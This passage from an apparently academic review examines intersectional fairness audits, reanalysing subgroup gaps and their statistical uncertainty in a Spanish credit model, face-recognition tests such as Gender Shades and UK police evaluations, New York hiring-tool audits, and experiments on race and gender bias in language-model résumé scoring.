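Kim and colleagues defend their small subgroups by noting that most contain more than 1,000 borrowers. This is true, but three of the six failures rest on subgroups of fewer than 1,000, and the gaps were measured on a test set that holds only 30% of the data. Kim and colleagues also note that fairness researchers often draw conclusions from the German Credit dataset, which has only 1,000 people in total, but this shows only that other studies have the same problem.

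A rough standard error for an average odds difference follows from the number of repayers $n_1$ and defaulters $n_0$ in each of the two groups:

$$\text{SE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{both groups}} \left[\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}\right]}$$

The test set should contain about 92 young married people who repaid and 83 who defaulted. Suppose that the comparison group has the model's overall rates of 86% and 59%, and that both rates are lower by 0.151 for the young and married. The standard error is then about 0.036, and the 95% range for the gap is −0.22 to −0.08. The same calculation for the other failures, and for one comparison that just passed, gives:

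| Comparison | Subgroup in the test set | Gap | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young vs older, married | 175 | −0.151 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| 1–2 children vs none, young | 429 | −0.140 | −0.19 to −0.09 |
| 3+ children vs none, single | 251 | −0.123 | −0.18 to −0.06 |
| Young vs older, 1–2 children | 429 | −0.121 | −0.17 to −0.08 |
| Single parents vs others, young | 350 | −0.121 | −0.17 to −0.07 |
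| 3+ children vs none, young | 11 | −0.144 | −0.43 to +0.14 |
| Young vs older, divorced | 35 | −0.099 | −0.26 to +0.06 |

The first five gaps are almost certainly real for this model. Each is at least four standard errors from zero, which is too far to be explained by chance, even across 40 comparisons. The figure for young people with three or more children comes from too small a group to interpret. The group has about 11 people, of whom about five repaid, so one more approval among those five would change the gap by 0.10. The paper counts the gap of −0.099 for young divorced people as a pass, but the test set includes only 35 of them, too few to tell whether the model passes or fails.

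All seven ranges include −0.10. The data show that the model approves young married people and young parents less often, but they are not precise enough to show whether any of these gaps exceeds the tolerance. Kim and colleagues could have reduced this uncertainty by splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the others, which would have given a prediction for every borrower. That would have cut the standard errors by about 45%. If the gap for young married people had stayed the same, its range would have been −0.19 to −0.11.

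These ranges account only for chance in who ended up in the test set. A model trained on a different 70% of the loans would give somewhat different gaps.

### The single-parent figure

Single parenthood is a combination of two of the other four attributes, marital status and number of children. The appendix lists 15,575 single people with one or two children and 836 with three or more. Their total, 16,411, is exactly the number of single parents, and the numbers of repayers also match. The "not single parents" group includes all 11,629 divorced people with children. The "single-attribute" check of single parenthood was therefore already a check of an intersectional subgroup, and comparing young single parents with other young people combines three attributes.

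The published gap for single parents, −0.026, is also inconsistent with the rest of the table. The gap between single parents and other borrowers is −0.121 among the young and −0.061 among older people, and it is −0.063 among women and −0.074 among men. An average of the two age gaps must lie between −0.121 and −0.061. Only a difference in age composition between single parents and other borrowers could move the overall gap to −0.026, and that effect is tiny here because the two groups differ little in age and the model barely distinguishes people by age alone.

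The published gap of −0.026 for single parents is probably an error, though the paper doesn't give enough information to find its source. Recombining the subgroups by either age or sex gives −0.066, and a calculation from the gaps for marital status and number of children gives −0.071. The corrected figure would still pass the fairness check. But when −0.026 is the starting point, every split of single parents, including those by sex, appears to reveal a worse gap. With −0.066, most of that apparent worsening disappears, leaving the gap for young single parents.

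### Refused repayers and refused defaulters

Kim and colleagues conclude from the negative gaps that the model denies loans to a higher proportion of creditworthy people in these subgroups. The average odds difference can't establish that, because it averages the gap in approval rates among repayers with the gap among defaulters. An average of −0.151 means that the two gaps add up to −0.302. If they are equal, the model refuses about 46 more of the 305 young married repayers than it would at the rate for older married people. That number rises to about 92 if the whole difference comes from repayers and falls to zero if it all comes from defaulters. The paper plots the two rates separately for three pairs of attributes, but not for age and marital status.

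A model can also produce such a gap while predicting equally well for everyone. Suppose a score puts every borrower into one of two bands. In every group, 80% of borrowers in the safe band repay, as do 40% in the risky band. The lender approves only the safe band. If 65% of older married people and 30% of young married people fall into the safe band, their overall repayment rates are 66% and 52%, as in the Spanish data.

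| | Older, married | Young, married |
|---|---|---|
| In the safe band | 65% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 79% | 46% |
| False positive rate | 38% | 12.5% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 80% | 80% |

The average odds difference is −0.29, nearly twice the gap that Kim and colleagues found, although all approved borrowers are equally good risks. The gap arises because fewer young married people appear to be safe borrowers, which lowers the approval rate among those who would have repaid.

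Economists call a closely related problem inframarginality. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain it with default rates in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. If a lender estimates every risk perfectly and approves everyone with a default risk below 10%, default rates will still differ between groups of borrowers when one group has more people just under the limit than another. A group's average depends on how risk is spread within the group as well as on the lender's standard.

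Under separation, the young married repayer has a complaint against such a lender, since an equally creditworthy older person has a much better chance of approval. Under sufficiency, there is no such complaint. Kim and colleagues report only separation for the combined groups, but sufficiency can be roughly estimated. If the gaps in true and false positive rate are equal, about 64% of the young married people whom the model approves would repay, compared with about 74% of the older ones. By the standard of sufficiency, the model would then be approving young married people too readily for their risk. Depending on how the gap is split between the two rates, however, the 64% could be anything from 51% to 77%. The same subgroup could therefore be wronged under separation and favoured under sufficiency, but the published figures are not enough to establish this.

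### Other credit studies

Most research on fairness in credit still looks at one attribute at a time. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024), which compares ordinary and fairness-adjusted models on common credit datasets, leaves combinations such as gender and race to future work. *findr* (2026) tests a new credit-scoring method on eight public datasets, each with age, split at 25, as the only sensitive attribute.

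The size of those datasets is one obstacle. South German Credit has 1,000 applicants, of whom 190 are young. If the same share of them were married as in the Spanish data, the whole dataset would contain about seven young married people, and a 20% test set would contain one or two. Give Me Some Credit has 150,000 applicants, but only 2% of them, about 3,000, are young.

Coots and colleagues did combine two attributes, and their result is a counterexample. They examined 79,251 personal loans made by a US online lender in 2019, with access to all the risk variables the lender used. They compared profit rather than error rates. If a lender prices its loans correctly for risk, loans to every group should earn about the same, and a group whose loans earn more is paying too much. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to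 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. So the pricing favoured men and Black borrowers, relative to how risky their loans turned out to be.

The lender would not release its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same variables, without race or gender. This model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, which would explain both differences.

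Splitting the loans by both race and gender changed the results little. Within each racial group, loans to men earned less than loans to women. The single-attribute results had already shown the direction of the disparity for every subgroup, and the split revealed no case like that of the young parents in Spain.

One reason for caution is that the lender estimated its borrowers' race from surnames and addresses and their gender from first names. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that such estimates can considerably understate racial disparities. Placing a borrower in the right combined group requires both estimates to be correct, so a gap that affected only Black women, for example, would be understated even more.

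US mortgage data allow finer splits, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report applicants' race, sex and age. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) uses 2019 records for about 183,000 applicants at three of the largest lenders, sorted into 115 combinations of sex, race and age. It tests whether complaints from refused applicants could reveal which groups fare worst, using simulated complaints about real refusals. It counts a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income.

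Applicants in the group that the tests flagged first were typically 1.5 to 2 times as likely as the average applicant to have healthy ratios and still be refused. (In one of the 36 setups the figure was only 1.05, and in another the test never flagged a group.) Real mortgage decisions therefore show large differences between combined groups. But the paper does not compare these with the differences by race, sex or age alone, so they may just be single-attribute gaps added together. And because the measure counts only applicants who have healthy ratios and are refused, a group with more financially healthy applicants can score higher even if lenders refuse it no more often.

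Of these studies, only the Spanish one shows combined gaps alongside the single-attribute gaps that hide them. It covers one lender, one country and one model, and the effect in its published table is concentrated in about 2,000 people.

### Applicants missing from the records

If the Spanish lender had already been turning away creditworthy young parents, those people would be missing from the data. Suppose 100 creditworthy young parents apply and the lender refuses 40 of them. A new model, tested on the 60 who got a loan, approves 48, so its true positive rate appears to be 80%. If it would also have refused the other 40, the real rate is 48%. The real rate could also be higher than 80%, if the new model would have approved more than 32 of those 40. An auditor with only the repayment records can't tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

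If past refusals fell mainly on one subgroup of young applicants, the people missing from the loan records would be a large part of that subgroup but a small part of all young applicants. Their absence would therefore distort subgroup comparisons more than single-attribute ones.

US mortgage application data include refused applicants but don't show whether anyone repaid. The mortgage company Freddie Mac publishes repayment data, but without race or gender. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) links the two sources, which share no identifier, and compares women with men among the resulting 9,195 borrowers. Splitting these borrowers further by race, age and family status would soon leave very few people in each subgroup. The linked data also exclude refused applicants, because they have no repayments to link.

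Comparing profits doesn't solve this problem either. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse minority applicants at random and offer fair terms to the rest, and the profits on its loans would still look equal across groups, so they limit their conclusions to pricing.

Even a complete list of approvals and refusals covers only part of what happens to applicants. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) examines more than 37 million US mortgage applications from 2018 to 2024 and distinguishes four points at which people drop out: some never complete the application, some withdraw it, some are refused, and some turn down the loan after approval. A selection rate calculated from approvals and refusals alone leaves out the first two groups and counts the last as a success. If young parents more often gave up before completing their applications,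 an audit of the lender's decisions would not detect it.

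## Evidence from audits of other working systems and real datasets

Records of past loans leave out everyone the lender refused. Audits of face analysis software don't have this problem, because the auditor chooses the photographs, knows the right answer for each one and sees every error.

### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs from 2017 that guess a person's sex from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, because these countries have many women in parliament and together cover a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist classified the faces by skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers merged the six types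 into "lighter" and "darker". They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin colours.

The table gives the share of each group whose sex the program got wrong. (The group sizes come from rounded percentages and may be off by one.)

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 567 | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
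| Men | 703 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker | 589 | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter | 681 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these error rates differently, as the share of wrong answers among the faces that a program labelled female (or male). That must be a mistake, because the rates match the published overall error rates only if they are shares of the actual women and men. Microsoft's rates, for example, then imply 61 errors on women and 18 on men, or 6.2% of everyone, close to the published 6.3%. Two of the paper's row labels seem to be swapped.

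In percentage points, the gaps are:

| | By sex | By skin type | Widest between subgroups | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 8.1 | 12.2 | 20.8 | 13.1 |
| Face++ | 20.6 | 11.8 | 33.8 | 28.6 |
| IBM | 14.7 | 19.2 | 34.4 | 15.9 |

All three programs tested in *Gender Shades* would have failed at least one single-attribute check at a tolerance of 10 points, although the paper is often cited as the classic case of a hidden gap. Those checks could not show which subgroup had most of the errors. Face++ did equally well on darker and lighter men, so its entire gap between skin types came from errors on women. Darker women were 21% of the sample but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each program's errors.

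The interaction is large and positive for all three programs when measured in differences. In ratios, it changes direction for IBM, whose error rate was 40 times as high for darker men as for lighter men, but only five times as high for darker women as for lighter women. The differences are more reliable here because the men's ratio depends on a single error among lighter men, a rate of 0.3%.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set of portraits because existing sets contained so few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's program had the same four subgroup error rates on a sample with IJB-A's makeup, the gap by sex would shrink from 8.1 to 3.8 points and the gap by skin type from 12.2 to 8.8. The program would then pass both checks while still misclassifying one darker-skinned woman in five. The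 same system can therefore pass or fail a single-attribute check depending on how the auditor chose the sample.

Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the sample sat in African parliaments, whose portraits were often less sharp and less uniform than the European ones. To test whether this explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the photographs were consistent and skin types varied. The three programs' error rates for darker women were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, much as before, and Microsoft's program made no errors on anyone else. They concluded that the photographs did not fully account for the gap. The South African sample included only about 27 lighter women, so the error rates for that subgroup are imprecise.

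When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%.

### Newer face models

Large subgroup gaps still turn up in 2026, at least in models that researchers train themselves. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trained two standard image models to guess sex from three public collections of photographs. They then split the results by personal attributes, such as race and age, combined with the conditions of the photograph, such as lighting and sharpness. These are the accuracies for one of the models, ResNet-50:

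| Collection | Overall | Worst group by one photo condition | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% (bright lighting) | 65.9% |
| FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% (low image quality) | 71.7% |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% (blurred) | 91.4% |

In the first two collections, the worst combination does far worse than the worst group defined by any one photo condition. In the CelebA row, the worst combination listed does better than the blurred group as a whole, even though some part of that group must do at least as badly as the whole. Aslam and colleagues ranked only combinations above a minimum size and may not have used blur to form them. Either choice could have removed the worst cases from the ranking.

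The worst combinations are small. The smallest group that could produce an accuracy of 65.91% is 44 people, with 29 right answers. For a group that size, the 95% range is roughly 52% to 80%. At the model's overall accuracy, 44 people would produce three or four errors, not 15, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, though it may have exaggerated its size. After the researchers retrained the model to give more weight to rare combinations, the worst accuracy was 74.19%. A group of 44 cannot produce that figure, so a different combination had apparently become the worst.

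The headline gap in *CIFA* is weaker evidence about intersectional subgroups than it appears, because lighting is not a personal attribute. *CIFA* also reports no accuracy by race alone or by race and sex together, so it doesn't show how much a check by race would have missed.

### UK police face searches

Police use face software for a different task, identifying an unknown person. The software compares a photograph of the person with a database and lists the faces whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. A false positive occurs when the person is not in the database but the software still lists someone. The harm falls on the person listed, who may become a suspect.

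In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. ID Tech reports that African American women were more likely than other groups to receive a false positive in database searches.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the fullest split for a system in use. The laboratory, which is the UK's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. It recruited 401 volunteers and compared their photographs with about 180,000 custody images, in equal numbers for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of these searches that produced a false positive was:

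| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| All | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The gap was 2.3 points by sex and 5.5 points by ethnicity, but 9.5 points between Black women and Black men, four times the gap by sex. The gap by sex is smaller mainly because Black women were only 30% of the women tested, so their higher rate was diluted in the average for all women. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, which may also have offset part of the gap, though that difference could be chance.

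Black men had a lower false match rate than the average for men, although the check by ethnicity alone would make their risk look high. Black women were 15% of the volunteers and accounted for roughly 55% of the false positives. The rate for Black women is based on just 60 people and has a 95% range of about 5% to 15%, but even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for Black men.

All of these gaps were within the 0.10 tolerance, even though the rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men.

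The size of the gap depends on the threshold. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but at 0.7 they occurred in 71.6% of searches for Black women and 26.8% of those for Black men.

The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly listed first if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. By its arrest figures, about 1% of searches would be for Black women and 69% for white men. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9% of the people wrongly listed first and white men 29%. The laboratory notes that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the bias of the software. If police searched for each subgroup equally often, Black women would be 37% of those wrongly listed first and white men 4%.

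Police run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), and a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match. The laboratory did not test how well those checks work. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied for a version with known bias because a more accurate one gave them fewer potential suspects. The police were also using an old release, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the vendor as saying that later upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

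### Police tests in which the split changed little

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and custody images. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the software found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no matches for those who were not, so there were no gaps between groups, whether defined by one attribute or two.

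A system that scores perfectly on this test could still make errors in use. Most of the volunteers' photographs were sharp, while police often search with images from security cameras. The national database also holds about 19 million images, roughly a hundred times as many as the test database, which creates more chances of a false match.

At a lower threshold of 2,343, the Idemia results show gender gaps in opposite directions that nearly cancel overall, but this pattern may be due to chance. The false positive rate was 0.9% for women and 1.0% for men. Among Black volunteers, it was 1.9% for women and 0.5% for men, and among Asian volunteers, it was 0.4% for women and 1.9% for men. There were only about 40 false positives in total, and the laboratory found none of these differences statistically significant.

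A third test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), covers live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. The laboratory used video of the volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software produced seven false alerts, and the laboratory judged it equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven alerts. Seven alerts are too few to establish a gap or to rule out a moderate one. At a threshold of 40 there were more alerts, and the pattern from the Cognitec test returned, with a false positive rate of 10.2% for Black women, 3.1% for Black men and under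 0.4% for white women and men.

The next table compares the false positive gaps in the three tests, in percentage points. Each company has its own scale for thresholds.

| Software and threshold | By sex | Widest by ethnicity | Widest between subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Idemia, 3,052 to 3,981 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idemia, 2,343 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Corsight, 55 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
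| Corsight, 40 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

In every row with errors, the widest subgroup gap exceeds both single-attribute gaps. This is partly automatic, because averaging subgroups together never widens the largest gap between them, and chance alone will usually make six small groups differ more than two large ones. The laboratory found significant differences between subgroups only in the Cognitec row and the last Corsight row.

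### Hiring tools

New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools to cover combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides it by the highest rate in the same set. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead. The city does not set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet. The four-fifths rule uses the same calculation, but in 1979 the federal agencies chose to leave out the combined subgroups.

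The city's rules let the auditor leave a category out of these ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give its size and selection rate. A percentage is an odd cutoff, since the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the category. Among 500 applicants, a category of 10 is exactly 2%, so the auditor must include it, even though one more rejection would change its rate by 10 points. Among four million, the auditor could leave out a category of 79,000.

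Few employers have published such audits. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found 18.

The rules also allow several employers to pool their data for one audit, but a study of a hiring tool in use suggests that pooling can hide disparities in individual positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, published in May 2026, covers four million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,700 positions at 150 employers. One vendor's tool assessed every application and recommended whether to advance the candidate. The researchers found no adverse impact by race when they pooled all the recommendations, but within individual positions the tool often failed the four-fifths rule. About 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool recommended their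 group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favoured group, another 40,000 of their applications would have advanced, about 1% of all applications in the study.

The researchers explain that disparities in opposite directions can cancel out across jobs. They give the example of a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. A composition effect could also contribute if Black applicants more often apply for jobs in which the tool recommends most candidates.

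This finding shows that averaging across jobs hid racial gaps in a system that employers use. It is not about intersectional subgroups, because a job is not a personal attribute. But it shows that averaging over a variable can hide racial gaps even if an anti-discrimination law would not list that variable. An auditor in New York could correctly calculate the results for every combination of sex and race and still miss these gaps by pooling the jobs.

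### Public records

In two recent studies, researchers looked for the same pattern in public data, using models they trained themselves. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) used city council data to predict crime rates in the electoral wards of Bristol, England. For each racial and religious group, they compared the model's errors in wards with high and low shares of residents from that group. Some single-attribute gaps were very large. One model, a random forest trained on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested on 2022, was off by 3.5 crimes per 1,000 people on average, but its error differed by 14.5 between wards with high and low shares of Chinese residents. Standard corrections often failed to reduce such gaps and sometimes widened them. Bo and colleagues then combined race and religion, and concluded that working on one attribute at a time can miss problems that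 may leave vulnerable groups worse off.

The unit in this study is a ward, so splitting the data by the shares of two groups compares kinds of neighbourhood rather than intersectional subgroups of people. A ward with many Black residents and many Muslim residents may have few who are both, and most Black Muslims may live in other wards.

In *Intersectional Divergence*, Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) analyzed individual records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained a model to predict people's COMPAS scores from their demographic details and arrest history, then compared its average error for white people and for everyone else. The racial gap in error was close to zero overall, but not among women. In a second dataset, from a long-running US survey of people's incomes, the gap was larger among men than among women, so an auditor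 who assumed that minority women always fare worst would have checked the wrong group.

These gaps are differences in how closely a model predicts a number, and they don't directly measure how courts treat defendants. The smallest of the four subgroups in the COMPAS data has 759 people, and Germino and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data, so that subgroup's error rate is based on about 150 people.

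### Causes and unrecorded attributes

Counting errors by subgroup does not reveal why a system makes them. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour itself may not be the whole cause. Darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the training photographs. The researchers could not test this idea because the vendors did not describe those photographs.

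The gap in false matches measured in the police tests depends partly on the database. The software can only confuse a person with someone in the database, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity, and the test database held about 30,000 images of each subgroup. If the 19 million images in the national database follow recent arrest figures, about 190,000 show Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 13 million show white men, more than 400 times as many. A search for a white man would then have far more chances of a false match than in the test, so the real gap could be much smaller than the measured one, or even reversed. The laboratory's balanced database allows a fair comparison of how the software handles different faces, but it doesn't reproduce the risk that police searches create.

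Auditors can get closer to the cause of a disparity by changing one attribute and holding everything else fixed. For example, researchers send language models identical résumés under different names. Auditors cannot do this with photographs of real people, who differ in many ways at once.

Every audit is also limited to the attributes recorded. *Gender Shades* classified each politician as male or female by name, title and appearance. Local Law 144 covers sex and race but not age or disability. The National Physical Laboratory recorded age, and in the Cognitec test people aged 21 to 29 had a false positive rate of 5.2%, against 0.1% for those over 41. It did not publish rates for age combined with sex and ethnicity. Young Black women may therefore have a rate well above the 9.9% for Black women overall, but dividing the 60 Black women among four age bands would leave about 15 in each.

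## Evidence from controlled experiments

The auditors of loan records and face software could not assign people's attributes. Young married borrowers differ from other borrowers in income, debts and much else, so the large interaction in the Spanish model does not prove that age and marriage caused it. An experimenter who sets the attributes can make all four combinations of two attributes equally common and alike in every other respect, which reduces the composition effect to zero. Any difference between the groups then comes from the attributes, and the difference of differences measures what the combination adds beyond their separate effects.

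Interaction is still harder to measure than a single-attribute gap. With $n$ cases in each of the four combinations and an outcome with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the gap by one attribute and $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the gap therefore takes four times as many cases. This is practical when a computer generates the cases, as in simulated data and résumés written for language models.

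### Simulated loans

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, asked whether the usual subgroup metrics detect interaction specifically or any gap between subgroups. They simulated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions. The simulation assigns each applicant's gender $G$ and race $R$ (each 0 or 1) by coin flip, generates education, income, savings and loan terms, and approves everyone whose combined score reaches a threshold. Bias shifts the threshold for people with $G=1$, for people with $R=1$, or for people with both ($G \times R = 1$).

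| Dataset | Strength of gender bias | Strength of race bias | Strength of bias on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera define multiple discrimination as a gap on each of two attributes with no interaction between them, intersectional discrimination as an interaction with no gap on either attribute alone, and compounded discrimination as both gaps plus the interaction.

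Kanubala and Valera applied four metrics to the approvals. Two compare the lowest subgroup rate with the highest, one compares each subgroup's rate with the overall rate, and one weights each subgroup's distance from the overall rate by the subgroup's size. Scores were highest for the compounded dataset, followed by the multiple, intersectional and single ones. They concluded that the metrics are more sensitive to added effects than to interaction, so audits may underestimate intersectional discrimination.

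These metrics cannot distinguish separate gaps from an interaction. The earlier lender, with two separate gaps of 0.08 and no interaction, approves 54% of people with both disadvantages and 70% of people with neither. If a lender approved 54% of people with both and 70% of everyone else, the interaction would be −0.16, but the ratio of lowest to highest rate would still be 77%.

The ranking of the datasets is weaker evidence, partly because the "intersectional" dataset does not meet its own definition. The bias falls only on people with both attributes, but they make up half of each group ($G=1$ and $R=1$), so half of their gap shows up in each single-attribute check. By Kanubala and Valera's definitions, this is compounded discrimination. An interaction without single-attribute gaps needs the crossed pattern in Kearns and colleagues' example, where people with both attributes or neither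 get one rate and people with exactly one get another. Coding the attributes as −1 and +1 before multiplying them would have produced this pattern.

The strengths of the biases do not explain the ranking either. If applicants' other features do not depend on gender or race, a subgroup's approval rate depends only on its total shift in the threshold. The largest total shift is 2.00 in both the single and the intersectional datasets, and 1.75 in the multiple one. The two metrics that compare the lowest rate with the highest should then be equal for the first two datasets and a little lower for the multiple one, but they were highest for the multiple one, so something else must have differed. The simulation also allows gender and race to affect education, income and loan terms, and Kanubala and Valera do not list the strengths of those effects. Chance could have contributed too, since they drew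 each dataset only once.

They also rescaled each metric so that its lowest score across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. This undercuts their finding that the metrics show no bias when there is none. A metric that wrongly showed a large gap in the unbiased dataset would still score 0 there if its gaps in the other four were larger.

### Résumés that differ in race and gender

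Researchers have long sent employers matched applications under different names to see whom they call back. The same method works on language models, which can read many more applications. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, drew work histories, education and skills at random from real résumés to create about 361,000 fictitious ones for 20 entry-level jobs. They gave each a name typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men, in equal numbers, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to score it from 0 to 100. These are the average scores relative to white men, after adjustment for the contents of the résumés:

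| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 |
| White | 0 | +0.223 |

In the model An and colleagues tested, Black men scored 0.303 below white men, while Black women scored 0.156 above white women. These gaps partly cancel when averaged, leaving a race gap of −0.074, which the researchers could barely distinguish from zero. The interaction, which is the difference between the two gaps, is 0.156 + 0.303 = 0.459, about as large as the gender gap of 0.452.

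Black women scored highest of the four groups, and Black men fared worst. If the separate effects of being Black and being a woman had added up, Black women would have scored 0.08 below white men, so the interaction worked in Black women's favour.

These differences are all small. If an employer interviewed everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants would qualify. Compared with white men, the chance of qualifying would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 higher for white women and 1.4 lower for Black men. The rate for Black men would be roughly 91% of the rate for Black women, which passes the four-fifths rule, and the difference of 3.1 points is well within the 0.10 tolerance. The experiment can therefore detect an interaction too small to make any of the usual audits fail.

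In 2025 An and colleagues published an expanded version in *PNAS Nexus*, adding four models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men below white men. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) simulated screening differently, by having models retrieve résumés, and also found the most discrimination against Black men.

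### Separating interaction from addition across many groups

When race and gender have two values each, there is only one interaction to estimate. With more attributes and values, there are hundreds of pairs to test, and researchers need a rule for deciding which ones interact. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, criticise a common rule that flags a combination if it is further from the average, or from a reference group, than either of its attributes alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. A Muslim woman is then $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ points from a Hindu man, so the rule flags the combination even though the two effects only add. The rule can also miss a real interaction when the separate effects point in opposite directions.

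Rahul and colleagues predict each answer with a regression that gives every attribute value its own effect but includes no interactions. They then measure the size of the average prediction error in each subgroup. To see how large it could be by chance, they flip the signs of individual errors at random, which keeps the effects of single attributes but removes any interaction.

To test both methods against known results, the researchers used real answers from language models to build 150 datasets that kept the effects of each attribute but contained no interactions. Each dataset had 738 pairs of attribute values. The common rule, with its usual significance test, wrongly flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset, compared with 0.09 for the new method. The researchers then added interactions of known size. The new method found 84% of them, while the common rule found 32% after the researchers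 replaced its significance test to fix the false alarms. This is a better test than the simulated loans because both methods had to find the same interactions. However, it somewhat overstates the new method's accuracy, because real answers are whole numbers and the test data were not. Rounding creates small interactions, and on rounded data the new method raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets.

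The method cannot single out a subgroup when there are only two attributes with two values each. If the four groups are equally large, their prediction errors all have the same magnitude, a quarter of the interaction. In An and colleagues' experiment, the error would be about 0.115 for every group, positive for Black women and white men and negative for the other two. The data show that race and gender interact, but one has to compare the four scores to see that Black men fare worst.

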